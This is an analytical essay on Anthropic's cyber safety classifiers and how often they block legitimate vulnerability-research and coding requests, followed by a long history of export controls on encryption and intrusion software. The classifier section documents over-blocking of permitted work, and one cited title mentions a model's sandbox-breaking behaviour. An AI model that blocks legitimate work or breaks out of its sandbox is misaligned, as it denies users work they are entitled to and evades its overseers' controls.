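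The permission for source code didn't directly cause this improvement, because Anthropic had already allowed that work in principle. But it may have helped indirectly, and Anthropic says the revised policy made the reduction possible. A classifier that has to stop people from searching source code for flaws must treat any question about whether a function is safe as a possible violation. Once the search is allowed, the classifier can let through many ordinary programming questions.

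### The 85% forecast

The forecast that Opus 5's classifiers would intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's came from tests Anthropic ran before the release, not from actual use. It covers all interventions, not only mistaken ones.

The baseline for the 85% reduction was probably unusually strict. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back at the start of July, it warned that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. If Anthropic used that classifier as the baseline, part of the reduction reverses an increase that was only a few weeks old.

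About 85 of every 100 interventions on Fable 5 would therefore disappear on Opus 5. Some were searches of source code that Anthropic now allows. Others were ordinary programming requests that the older classifier mistook for something worse, or that fell inside its wider safety margin. Anthropic hasn't published how many were in each group. Mowshowitz attributes part of the drop to the new permission but suspects that Anthropic also improved the classifiers "quite a bit".

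A benchmark result supports that suspicion. FrontierBench is a set of 74 difficult computer tasks, including physics simulation, mechanical design and formal proofs, and few of them probably involve searching for vulnerabilities. Anthropic reports in the capabilities section of the system card that safety classifiers flagged 5% of API calls (the individual messages a program sends to the model) on Opus 5 and 42% on Fable 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never triggered its safety classifiers on the same tasks.

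The figures for API calls make the problem look more widespread than it was. The flagged calls on Fable 5 all came from 26% of the attempts, so those attempts must have been longer than average. On Opus 5 they came from 4%. With five attempts at each of the 74 tasks, the number of affected attempts fell from about 96 on Fable 5 to 15 on Opus 5. That drop of about 85% matches Anthropic's forecast, though this may be a coincidence.

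Few of these tasks seem to call for vulnerability finding, so the permission for source code probably explains little of the drop. Better cyber classifiers may not explain all of it either. FrontierBench includes computational biology, and Fable 5 had much stricter biology safeguards than Opus 5. Anthropic reports a single figure for all its safety classifiers on this benchmark, so some of the blocks on Fable 5 may have been unrelated to cybersecurity.

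The benchmark also gives an idea of how much mistaken blocks lower performance. Fable 5 scored 33.7% and Opus 5 scored 44.4%. Both passed flagged calls to Opus 4.8, which scored 18.7% when it did all the tasks itself. Fable 5 might have done better if it had kept the work that went to the weaker model, although Fable 5 and Opus 5 also differ in other ways.

### Separating the rule from the tuning

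Later models offer a better comparison because Anthropic has kept the rule the same while changing how cautiously the classifiers apply it. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 blocked vulnerability finding about as often as Opus 5 but blocked more of the defensive coding sample. It still blocked significantly less of that sample than Fable 5 did. Two models with the same rule can therefore differ noticeably in how often they block harmless work, and Fable 5.1's wider safety margin probably explains much of its difference from Opus 5.

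The most recent figures, reported by Pogorelec (2026) in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, come from Anthropic's early testing of Fable 5.2 across its chat, coding and office-work apps. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. If those were the only two kinds of block, roughly three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks must have been for cybersecurity.

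Fable 5.1 already allowed everyone to search source code, so that permission can't explain the 60% drop. Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as before. If that is true, many of the blocks on Fable 5.1 protected nobody, and Anthropic could remove them without changing its policy on source code or binaries. This makes it more plausible that better tuning also accounted for a large part of the 85% drop between Fable 5 and Opus 5.

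A low block rate therefore isn't evidence that the rule is well chosen. A company could apply a bad rule with very few mistakes, or a good one so cautiously that developers hardly benefit from it.

### Which unpublished figures would settle the question?

To test the rule, Anthropic would need to estimate the numbers of malicious and legitimate requests for each type of file, the four numbers used in the worked example. Counting only malicious binary requests wouldn't be enough, because the file type would reveal nothing about intent if attackers were just as common among people who search source code.

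The counts would have to come from a large random sample of all vulnerability-finding requests, including those that no probe flagged. With the invented numbers, 10,000 binary requests would include about 60 malicious ones, but Anthropic would need to examine about 135,000 source-code requests to find that many.

A language model alone couldn't safely do the sorting. Suppose the model correctly labels every malicious request but also labels 1% of legitimate ones as malicious. In the worked example, it would count 1,599 malicious binary requests instead of 600, and 9,391 malicious source-code requests instead of 400. Malicious requests would then appear only about 1.5 times as common among binary requests as among source-code requests, when the true figure is about 13 times. Links to confirmed attacks would be better evidence than the model's labels, though they would miss attackers whom nobody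 has caught.

A breakdown of the interventions on Fable 5 would be much easier to produce. Anthropic could publish how many were for each of three categories, searches of source code, searches of binaries and ordinary programming, along with the same figures for Opus 5. Outsiders could then see how much of the 85% came from the new permission.

None of these counts would give H/B, which depends on how much damage an attack does and how much a blocked developer loses. But Anthropic must have made some judgement about H/B to block one kind of search and allow the other. If it published even a rough range for H/B along with the four counts, anyone could check whether the rule follows from them.

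## Why did security researchers oppose the export controls on intrusion software?

Export controls require a government licence to send certain goods, software or technical information abroad. Governments have twice applied them to software that serves both defence and attack, first to encryption in the 1990s and then to "intrusion software" in 2013. Each time, they had to describe the dangerous kind in technical terms. "Intrusion software" was a new term for programs that get past a device's protections, and many security researchers thought the description covered their own work.

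### Printed code, source code and compiled code

In the early 1990s, US law treated encryption software as a munition because foreign targets could use it to hide messages from American intelligence. In February 1994 the engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department whether export controls covered *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier with printed source code for encryption programs. The department said they did not. Karn then asked about a diskette with the same source code, and the department classified it as a defence article, on a list that also covers tanks and radar.

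Karn sued and lost. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), a federal district court found it rational to treat the book and the diskette differently. Anyone could type in the code from the book, but Karn had conceded that this took more time and effort than using the diskette. He also argued that the source code encrypts nothing until somebody compiles it, and that people abroad could already get it. The court declined to weigh the danger because it regarded that as a foreign policy decision for the president.

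So a rule based on form can have a sensible reason. The encryption rule restricted the form that was easier to use, while Anthropic's rule restricts the form that is harder for a model to use, because of an assumption about who has that form.

Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, had described an encryption method called Snuffle in an academic paper, in source code, and in English instructions that followed the code almost word for word. Under the same controls, the State Department first told him that he needed a licence for all three, and later exempted only the paper.

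Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly to protest export controls that covered encryption programs but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short value that nobody can feasibly turn back. He used it to show that a programmer could build an encryption program around a hash function, so anyone could turn uncontrolled software into the controlled kind.

In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled two to one that the licensing rules violated the constitutional protection of speech. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. It did not decide whether object code (compiled code) has the same protection. A September order in *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice* (1999) withdrew the ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case.

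Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department, which had taken over the controls on civilian encryption, let him export a printed chapter of his textbook but required a licence for an electronic version that contained controlled code. Another appeals court ruled in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the constitution protects source code as speech, but it sent the case back to the lower court because the government had just amended the rules.

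In all three disputes, the important distinction was between paper and electronic files. Electronic source code and compiled code both needed a licence. The government later allowed people to publish encryption source code online if they notified it. In *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, also stopped controlling compiled versions of such code once they were public, reasoning that anyone could download them. This left the published source code subject to the regulations even though the compiled version no longer was. The bureau dropped the notification requirement for certain published source code a decade later, according to *Spring Cleaning* (2021), a summary by the law firm Goodwin.

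### Spyware and the 2013 controls

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states (41 in 2015) that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods whose export they will control. They adopt changes by consensus each December, and each state then writes them into its own rules.

In 2012 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported that Bahraini activists had received spyware made by Gamma, a British-German company. It also linked spyware from the Italian company Hacking Team to attacks on journalists in Morocco and on a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates. Export controls already covered many such products, but mainly because they contained encryption.

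In December 2013 the Wassenaar states added two groups of items to their list. One covered equipment for monitoring internet traffic across a network. The other concerned intrusion software and caused most of the argument.

A program has to meet two conditions to count as intrusion software:

- **Evasion.** Somebody has specially designed or modified it to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus software, or to defeat "protective countermeasures".
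- **Effect.** It takes or changes data, or it changes a program's "standard execution path" so that instructions from outside can run.

The definition gives three examples of protective countermeasures. Data Execution Prevention stops a processor from running stored data as if it were instructions. Address Space Layout Randomization (ASLR) puts the parts of a program at unpredictable places in memory, so an attacker can't easily find them. A sandbox limits a program's access to the rest of the device.

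Phone spyware clearly meets both conditions. Many exploits do too, because they must get past these protections before they can run an attacker's instructions. A proof of concept that only crashes a program generally meets neither.

The definition of intrusion software doesn't distinguish source code from binaries, and it explicitly excludes debuggers and reverse engineering tools such as decompilers. So the Wassenaar states chose not to restrict the tools for studying binaries, while Anthropic's rule blocks one of the main uses of those tools.

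The states didn't put intrusion software itself on the control list. They listed the things people use to make or operate it.

| Entry | What it controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4.A.5 | Systems and equipment for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software | A server from which police control the spyware on suspects' phones |
| 4.D.4 | Software for the same purposes | A program that builds a separate copy of the spyware for each target |
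| 4.E.1.c | Technology for developing intrusion software | Unpublished instructions for getting out of a phone's sandbox |

Further entries covered software and technology for making the items in the first two rows.

Bratus, Capelis and colleagues suggest a reason for this two-step design in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software … Put Security Research and Defense At Risk* (2014). Controls on malware itself would have stopped researchers from sending each other samples. They could also have treated victims as exporters, such as a journalist who flew abroad with spyware on her phone.

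### How the technology entry covered exploit research

In export law, "technology" means the specific information someone needs to develop, produce or use a product. It can take the form of documents, advice or training. Published information is normally exempt.

Suppose a researcher in Ohio finds a serious flaw in a browser made by a Norwegian company. She writes an exploit that escapes the browser's sandbox and wants to send the company everything it needs to fix the problem. The next table shows how the 2013 wording applies to what she might send.

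| What she sends | Would the 2013 wording control it? |
|---|---|
| A description of the flaw and its cause | Probably not, unless it also explains how to exploit the flaw |
| The finished exploit | No, because intrusion software itself is not on the list |
| Private notes on how she got past the sandbox | Yes, as technology for developing intrusion software |
| A program that writes such exploits automatically | Yes, as software for generating intrusion software |
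| The same notes after she has published them | No |

A researcher could send an exploit without a licence but would need one to explain how she wrote it. Even this distinction is hard to draw, because a skilled reader could learn much of the method from the exploit's source code.

The exemption for published work could also discourage researchers from reporting flaws privately. They usually tell the software's maker first and publish the details only after a patch is released, so that attackers can't use them in the meantime. Under the 2013 wording, the private report could need a licence, but immediate publication would not.

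### The American proposal of 2015

The European Union brought the new controls into force at the end of 2014. The United States normally adopts Wassenaar changes within a year, but this time the bureau was worried about the effect on legitimate cyber-defence work. It took the unusual step of asking for comments on a draft, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls to Combat Malicious Cyber Activities*.

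The Bureau of Industry and Security published its draft, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, on 20 May 2015. The draft would have required a licence for every destination except Canada and removed the usual exceptions, apart from some for exports on behalf of the US government. The bureau planned to treat some buyers differently from others.

| Who would receive the item | How the bureau planned to treat the application |
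|---|---|
| US companies and their subsidiaries, outside countries of concern such as China and Russia | Favourably |
| Business partners in allied countries with a contract and a business need | Favourably |
| The governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom | Favourably |
| Anyone else | Case by case, taking human rights into account |

The bureau would normally refuse applications to export products that "have or support" zero-day exploits or rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence on a machine. Applicants had to explain how their product excluded such features or state that it had them, and the bureau could ask for the relevant source code.

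The Wassenaar definition mentions neither zero-days nor rootkits, and the draft did not define them. A penetration-testing program that lets customers add their own exploits arguably "supports" zero-days even if it comes with none. A product's status could also change while its code stayed the same, since a flaw stops being a zero-day once the maker of the affected software learns of it.

The bureau confirmed in its introduction that the controls would extend to ordinary security work. They would cover penetration-testing products that use intrusion software to find vulnerabilities, and the controlled technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". The word *proprietary* excluded published research, but the controls could still cover a confidential report to a software maker.

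The bureau admitted it didn't know how the rule would affect businesses. It thought most of the products were already subject to encryption controls, and it expected to issue broad licences to certain types of user. It asked companies how many extra licence applications they would have to make, and whether the rule would harm vulnerability research or their ability to protect networks.

While the comment period was still open, the bureau tried to calm critics by publishing answers to frequently asked questions. In one answer, it said that information about a vulnerability, including its causes, would not be controlled. But such answers don't change the wording of a regulation. Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College and the lead author of the 2014 critique, argued in a formal comment on the last day of the period that the answers had fixed neither the proposal's breadth nor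 its ambiguity (Bratus 2015).

The Commerce Department's 2015 draft rule drew more than 300 public comments, by Akin Gump's count. Learn Export Compliance, a website on export law, says they came from industry and civil society, and that many of them warned that the rule's language would discourage legitimate research. Before the end of July the department decided to rewrite the rule, and the draft never took effect. The Verge's *The US is rewriting its controversial zero-day export policy* reports that an official promised a "quite different" version and a second round of comments.

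### Did the definition describe ordinary software?

Zetter (2015) reported in Wired that critics compared the proposal to the encryption controls of the 1990s. Bratus and his colleagues had drawn the same comparison a year earlier and had made the most detailed technical case against the definition. They argued that the definition describes techniques programmers use everywhere, much as carpenters use saws and hammers.

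One of the researchers' main examples is Detours, a Microsoft library that intercepts what a program is doing and redirects it to other code. Programmers use it to find errors, monitor software and install urgent repairs, but malware authors use it too. Another example is hot-patching, or repairing a program while it runs. A hot-patching tool must search memory for the parts it has to change, which reveals the locations that ASLR has hidden.

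These examples are easier to judge against both conditions of the definition.

| Software | Does it meet the evasion condition? | Does it meet the effect condition? | Is it intrusion software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Firefox add-on | No, it uses an interface that the browser provides | Yes | No |
| Detours | Not in normal use | Yes | Probably not |
| A hot-patching tool | Arguably, because it finds what ASLR hides | Yes | Unclear |
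| A phone jailbreak, which removes the manufacturer's restrictions | Yes, it breaks out of a sandbox | Yes | Yes |

Bratus and colleagues overstate the problem for the first two. They conclude that Detours "squarely fits" the definition because they treat the change to the execution path as its central part. But a program must also have been designed or modified to meet the evasion condition.

Their argument is stronger for the last two rows. They point out that a program that has to work on a protected machine must deal with the protections, whatever its author's goal. A licensing officer would have to decide whether the author designed the tool to defeat ASLR or merely to repair software on machines that use it, which is the kind of judgement about purpose that the definition was supposed to make unnecessary.

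They also found that the exclusions don't match how programmers work. The definition excludes finished products such as debuggers, but programmers build and share software in smaller parts. For example, a debugger pauses a program by diverting it to other code. If somebody released only the part that does this, without the windows and menus, a judge might not accept that it was still a debugger.

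The objection that fits the text best concerns tools that generate exploits automatically. Large programs have far more bugs than anyone can fix at once, and many of them are harmless. An automatic exploit generator searches for bugs that an attacker could use and proves it by producing a working exploit, so developers can fix those bugs first.

A tool that generates exploits fits the description in entry 4.D.4 almost exactly whenever those exploits defeat protective countermeasures, because it is then software designed to generate intrusion software. The entry applies whether the user wants to repair a program or break into it. "Exploits are proofs of vulnerabilities," Bratus told the technology site Engadget in *Weaponizing code* (2015). The 2013 wording left each exploit uncontrolled but required a licence to export the tools for producing exploits in bulk. Bratus and colleagues note that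 software generally improves as work that programmers once did by hand moves into libraries and then into automatic tools.

### Technique or purpose?

In a later essay, *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*, Bratus (2015) traces the trouble to the attempt to define a technology without referring to its use. He grants that this approach is well established in export control and attractive because it avoids judging anyone's intent, but he argues that it fails for software. The wish to avoid judging intent also lies behind the proposal by Linder and colleagues to assess requests to AI models by technical content alone.

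The 2014 critique proposed that the law instead control "exfiltration software", which secretly sends data out. Bratus and his colleagues reasoned that surveillance requires the watcher to receive data from the victim's device. Their definition covers software designed to transmit data that it did not create, unless the person who created the data or an administrator of the computer has given informed permission. It also covers software that sends data out of a network without direction from a user or administrator there.

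The proposal would cover Hacking Team's main product but not exploits or the tools that generate them. It also wouldn't cover a penetration tester who copies files to prove that a client's network is insecure, because the client has agreed to the test. But the proposal adds consent to the technical description, and an exporter can't establish consent by inspecting the software. The same remote-access program may run with permission on one computer and without it on another.

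It would also leave a gap. One company could sell a government an exploit without a licence, and the government could then buy the part that sends the data from another company or write it itself. Writing a program that copies files to a server is much easier than finding a way into a modern phone, so the drafters of the 2013 controls had some reason to include the means of getting in.

### Sharing bugs across borders

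Large technology companies were more concerned about their daily work than about the definition. In a post for Google, Martin and Willis (2015) warned that the company might need thousands of export licences, "maybe even tens of thousands". Google's engineers work in many countries and discuss vulnerabilities in emails, bug-tracking systems, instant messages and meetings. Google also pays outside researchers for reports, and by 2015 it had paid more than $4 million to people from over 30 countries.

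Under US law, sharing technical information with a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. The controls could therefore have required an engineer in California to get a licence before explaining an unpublished exploit technique to a German colleague at the next desk.

Google's forecast is hard to check. Martin and Willis didn't show how they reached it, and the bureau's broad licences might have covered thousands of exchanges at once. Google's subsidiaries in most countries would also have received favourable treatment. But Google would still have had to apply, and independent researchers would have gained little from that treatment. The bureau defined a foreign business partner as someone under contract to the US company. A freelance researcher who had just sent in their first bug report would usually not qualify, so Google's detailed technical reply could have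 required case-by-case review.

Google also disagreed with the bureau's answer that information about vulnerabilities would not be controlled. The rule's wording justified Google's concern. A good report of a serious browser flaw often explains how an attacker could get past the browser's protections, to show the maker how urgent the repair is, and that explanation also helps people develop intrusion software.

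Google wanted a permanent exception for anyone who reports controlled information to a manufacturer to get a flaw fixed. It also wanted to be free to share information about intrusion software with its own engineers anywhere. It thought only the Wassenaar states could repair the underlying definition. Under the exception for reports, whether the controls applied would have depended on who received the information and why, which the technical definition leaves out.

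SIA, the US semiconductor industry's trade association, raised a related problem. It told the bureau that companies use live rootkits and malware to test their own defences, and it wanted an exemption for software used in "defensive measures", a term Congress was then using in several cybersecurity bills. The exemption would have protected much of this testing, but exporters would have had to know what their customers intended to do with the software, and customers could lie about that.

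### Responding to a break-in

Katie Moussouris, who had started Microsoft's bug bounty programme and in 2015 worked at the bug bounty company HackerOne, argued that incident responders couldn't wait for export licences while an attack was under way. When attackers use the same method against organisations in several countries, the responders have to exchange technical details quickly.

The two-step design protects part of this work. A responder in Texas who finds malware on a server can send the sample to a colleague in Japan, because the controls don't cover intrusion software itself. But attackers also leave behind the programs they use to control their malware, and 4.D.4 covers those programs with no exception for people who find them on a victim's machine.

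The technology entry causes a similar difficulty because it defines technology by what the information makes possible, which can't separate defensive uses from offensive ones. An analyst's report on how a piece of malware escaped detection helps other defenders recognise it, but would also help somebody write a new version. The text supported Moussouris's objection. The Wassenaar states accepted it in 2017, when they excluded technology exchanged for incident response or vulnerability disclosure, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

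### Were the fears exaggerated?

Human rights groups had campaigned for controls on spyware and didn't want to lose them, but some saw early that the controls might also cover security research tools. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* explains that a definition has to be broad enough to cover new versions of a surveillance product, yet specific enough to exclude other tools. The group reported that experts who had helped draft and negotiate the controls had answered some of its questions.

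By the time the US published its draft rules, Privacy International had received assurances that nobody intended to control exploits and that researchers would remain free to study, develop and even sell them. Its *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) reports these assurances but says the draft lacked "strong and clear protections" for research, and urges security experts to send comments.

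The assurances were partly accurate. The control list does not include exploits, and critics who claimed it did were wrong. But the rule still controls the unpublished knowledge needed to develop an exploit, so the exemption gives limited reassurance to people who develop exploits for a living. The bureau's reference to proprietary research on exploitation is also hard to reconcile with the claim that research was safe from the controls.

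In a history of the debate, Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) describe intrusion software as implicitly tied to vulnerabilities and exploits, which export controls had not covered before. That helps explain why negotiators had a commercial spyware system in mind, while researchers reading the same words recognised the individual techniques inside it.

Some of the damage came from the American draft rather than from Wassenaar. The Wassenaar lists generally exempt software that is widely sold to the public or freely available, but the bureau proposed to withhold the mass-market part of that exemption from these products. The digital rights group EFF gives the example of jailbreaking tools, which the general exemption would release even if the 2013 entries covered them. The US draft might not have released them. The bureau could have fixed this without reopening the international agreement. The technology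 entry was harder to fix, because an exemption for mass-market software doesn't cover private technical information.

In its submission to the bureau, the human rights group Privacy International proposed keeping the controls but limiting them to carefully chosen surveillance technologies, with explicit exceptions for research. It also wanted officials to consider the developer's intent, the buyer and the likely use. The group disagreed with the researchers about how much to control, but both wanted licence requirements to depend on more than a technical description of the software.

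The licence requirement could discourage research even though it was not a ban and officials planned to approve most harmless exports. Large companies are best placed to deal with licensing, but Google said it found the rules too complex even with a team of lawyers. A student or part-time bug hunter has no such team, and may drop a project rather than ask the government about it.

### What harm did the controls do to research?

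Most of the 2015 comments predicted what the US draft would do, but it never took effect, so nobody can check those predictions against American experience. Europe and Japan did adopt the controls, and the few known cases of their effects come from there.

One case concerns a student who blogged as tekwizz123. According to a fellow researcher's blog, RCE Security, he left details out of the published version of his dissertation in 2015 because he was unsure what the controls allowed. The 2013 wording probably didn't require this, since published information is exempt. The fellow researcher also wrote that researchers need a licence to disclose intrusion software privately to a vendor, although intrusion software is not on the control list. The case shows that confusion about the controls caused harm, but it is weak evidence that the controls, read correctly, would have stopped the work.

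HP had plenty of legal advice, but in September 2015 it withdrew from running Mobile Pwn2Own, a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo, because it was difficult to get export licences quickly enough. Contestants at such events demonstrate new exploits and explain them privately to the organiser, which passes the details to the phone's maker. Those private explanations are the kind of technology that 4.E.1.c covers, so HP's concern, unlike the student's, followed from the text.

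Bratus and colleagues also suggest that the encryption controls of the 1990s held back secure communication just as engineers were designing the internet's basic systems, which then developed without encryption at their core. They pose this as a question, and it would be hard to prove, because early computers were slow and many customers didn't ask for encryption. If they are right, the harm from controls on research could take years to appear and would be difficult to trace.

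Two cases can't establish how much research the controls prevented. People rarely announce projects they decide not to start, and critics had a reason to publicise every example they could find. A better test would compare how often European and American researchers reported flaws to foreign software makers before and after the EU adopted the controls, but no such comparison appears to exist.

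## How were the export definitions revised, and what did the revision achieve?

In December 2016 the Wassenaar states narrowed the description of the programs that need an export licence. A year later they added exclusions for software updates, reporting vulnerabilities and responding to break-ins. They did not change the definition of intrusion software.

| Part of the list | 2013 text | Text since December 2017 |
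|---|---|---|
| Definition of intrusion software | Software that evades monitoring or defeats protections, and that takes data or runs outside instructions | Unchanged |
| Systems and software (4.A.5 and 4.D.4) | For generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software | For the generation, command and control, or delivery of intrusion software |
| Software updates | No exclusion | 4.D.4 excludes programs that only deliver authorised updates |
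| Technology (4.E.1) | No exclusion | Excludes vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response |

### What the new wording covers

"Command and control" is the security term for giving orders to a hostile program and collecting what it sends back. The 2013 phrase "communication with" was broader. For example, an analyst might write a program that poses as an attacker's server and records what a malware sample sends to it. The 2013 text arguably covered this program, because it is designed to communicate with intrusion software. Under the new wording it probably needs no licence, because it gives the malware no orders.

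The words "generation" and "delivery" stayed, so the list still covers the automatic exploit generators that Bratus and colleagues defended in 2014. It also still covers commercial penetration-testing software, which the Wassenaar Arrangement's slide presentation *Major changes made to the WA-LISTS 2012-2016* (2017) gives as an example of a controlled item, along with malware toolkits for the police. The presentation's examples of uncontrolled items include malware samples, bug bounty reports and open-source penetration-testing software. The open-source tools may do the same work as the commercial ones, but the controls don't apply to software that anyone can get.

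The original definition had the side effect of covering update programs, because they put new instructions into software on somebody else's machine, much as an attacker does. The revision exempts an update program if it works only with the permission of the system's owner or administrator, and if the updated software is neither intrusion software nor a tool for running it. The first condition is a test of consent, like the one Bratus and colleagues had proposed, and a company can meet it by building its updater to ask permission first.

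The exclusions for technology matter most to researchers. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them, in order to get it fixed. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for dealing with it. Both definitions depend on who receives the information and why. The control does not apply to a researcher's private notes on escaping a browser's sandbox if she sends them to the browser's maker so it can fix the flaw, but it does apply if she sells them to a company that trades in exploits.

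These exclusions don't cover systems or software, a limit that some early commentators overlooked. CyberScoop, a news site, reported Katie Moussouris's view that researchers would no longer need to worry about licences to sell or share their tools abroad. Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) welcomed the change partly because defenders need to share the tools that control botnets (networks of hijacked computers). But a botnet's control program is software under 4.D.4, so the new exclusion doesn't cover it. Each government had to address that gap in its own rules.

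### Who negotiated the changes

According to *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018), Britain and France had negotiated the 2013 controls. The United States pressed for the revision after American companies and researchers rejected its draft rule. The revision needed the agreement of every other member of the Wassenaar Arrangement.

In March 2016 the US commerce secretary, Penny Pritzker, said the government would try to remove the intrusion software controls altogether. Hinck writes that the American team failed that December to win agreement on narrower language, and both he and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) date the command-and-control wording to 2017. However, the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2017) for the 2016 meeting already lists an amendment to both entries, and the slides from July 2017 show the new wording. The first round of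 talks therefore produced some change, though much less than Pritzker had wanted.

Members of Congress from both parties then urged the Trump administration to try again. The delegation included technical experts from the security community. One of them, Moussouris, wrote in The Hill that they had worked to prevent unintended consequences, especially disruption to internet defences. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2017) records the resulting note on updates and the exclusions for disclosure and incident response.

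The United States got protection for the exchanges that had most worried its researchers. The governments that wanted the controls kept the licence requirement for exporting spyware platforms and for sharing private knowledge of how to develop intrusion software with anyone except the people fixing a problem. They also kept an explicit right to check that exporters relying on the exclusions follow the rules. Hinck doubted that the new text would help legitimate security tools that fit the broad definition but aren't used for disclosure or incident response.

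### License Exception ACE

The United States took almost four more years to put the revised controls into its own law. BIS issued an interim rule, *Information Security Controls* (Federal Register, 2021), which took effect in March 2022, and published the final version that May. The rule added the Wassenaar entries to the American control list and created License Exception ACE (Authorized Cybersecurity Exports), a standing permission to export without applying for a licence.

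An exporter has to work out first whether an item is on the list and then whether ACE covers the transaction. BIS's *License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE) Flowchart* has a separate chart for each step. The second chart is almost entirely about where the item is going, who will receive it, what it is for and what the exporter knows.

| Who receives the listed item | Does the exporter need a licence? |
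|---|---|
| Anyone in the most heavily sanctioned countries, such as Iran and North Korea | Yes |
| A government body of a country that raises security, weapons-proliferation or arms-embargo concerns | Usually |
| A private recipient in a country of national-security or arms-embargo concern, such as Vietnam | Yes, with exceptions for some recipients and for disclosure and incident response |
| Most other recipients | No |
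| Anyone, if the exporter knows or has reason to know of unauthorised use | Yes |

In the third row, ACE favours banks and other financial firms, insurers, civil medical institutions, and the subsidiaries of US companies. An American company can send them listed tools connected with intrusion software without a licence. BIS may have chosen these organisations because they need to test their defences and are unlikely to sell spyware.

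"Government" covers ministries, police forces, state research institutes and anyone who acts on a government's behalf. It also covers a utility or airline if a government controls at least 25% of the voting shares or can appoint most of the board. BIS makes limited exceptions for Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan, whose national incident response teams may receive listed items to deal with an attack or a reported flaw.

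The condition in the last row concerns attacks on the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems, which in practice means reading, changing or blocking them without permission from the owner, operator or administrator. American export law treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it, so an exporter can't avoid the condition by ignoring obvious signs. Several commenters asked BIS to explain when a seller would have "reason to know" of unauthorised surveillance. BIS referred them to its general advice on knowing one's customers and declined to write advice specific to security products.

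BIS also had to stop exporters from avoiding the condition by adding encryption to a listed tool. Much penetration-testing software uses encryption, which puts it under the older encryption controls. Those controls have their own licence exception, which in 2021 had no matching condition about unauthorised use. In the final rule, BIS closed this gap by adding the same condition to the encryption exception. Bernstein's Snuffle had exposed a similar weakness in the encryption controls of the 1990s.

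### One flaw report under the new rule

The researcher in Ohio who found a flaw in a Norwegian company's browser can now send the company a proof of concept, her exploit and her private notes without a licence. BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) address almost exactly this case. The exploit was never on the list, and the notes count as vulnerability disclosure because the company will use them to fix the flaw. She needs licence exception ACE only if she also sends listed software. The next table covers other recipients and purposes, assuming she has no reason to suspect misuse.

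| What she sends, and why | Private company in Norway | Private company in Vietnam | Vietnamese government agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exploit, to get the flaw fixed | Not on the list | Not on the list | Not on the list |
| Her private notes, to get the flaw fixed | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| A program that generates such exploits, to get the flaw fixed | ACE applies | ACE applies | Licence needed |
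| The same notes, for general research | ACE applies | Licence needed | Licence needed |

In the middle rows, the agency may receive the notes but not the program. The exclusion for technology applies to every type of recipient, but she needs ACE for the program, and ACE has no general exception for disclosure to such governments. In the last row, the notes are the same, but the recipient isn't responsible for repairing anything. If she meant to publish the research, a separate exemption for fundamental research might apply.

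The revision answers one of the strongest objections from 2015, that a private report could need a licence while immediate publication didn't. Neither now needs a licence. BIS also says it won't ask companies for the details of a zero-day exploit, because exploits aren't controlled. Under its 2015 draft, it could have asked for the source code of products that contained them.

The rules also address Google's complaint about colleagues in the same office. The restriction on private recipients in countries such as China and Vietnam doesn't apply when an employee explains controlled technology to a foreign colleague while both are in the United States. The restrictions on sanctioned countries, government representatives and unauthorised use still apply.

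In other cases, a small fact decides whether a licence is needed. In one of BIS's examples, a security specialist plans to train a business partner's defenders in a country of concern. ACE would allow this if only the defenders attended, but the partner has also invited a few government officials and their consultants. The specialist therefore needs a licence, even if the lesson and the software are the same.

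### The European approach

Dechert's *Export Controls* (2017), a law firm's summary for European exporters, lists the same exclusions for updates, disclosure and incident response. The European Union went further in its 2021 regulation on dual-use exports, which lets governments require a licence for some surveillance products that are not on any control list (Article 5).

According to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, the article covers cyber-surveillance items that may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. National authorities can tell an exporter that a sale needs a licence. An exporter whose checks reveal such an intended use must report it to the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. JD Supra's *A New Era of Export Controls Begins* adds that individual countries may impose further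 licence requirements and that the regulation has a system for notifying other member states.

Suppose a Dutch company sells unlisted software for secretly mapping who sends messages to whom. A foreign interior ministry orders it, and the company finds credible reports during its background check that the ministry tracks journalists. The company has to notify the Dutch authorities. If the buyer were a police force with no such record, the same software might need no licence.

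The United States starts with a list of controlled items, then uses the recipient and purpose to decide which transactions need no licence. Article 5 instead lets European officials control unlisted items based on their purpose, but only if the items are surveillance products. Officials therefore still have to decide what an item is before they consider its use. A tool that looks for flaws in a customer's own programs would rarely count as a surveillance product.

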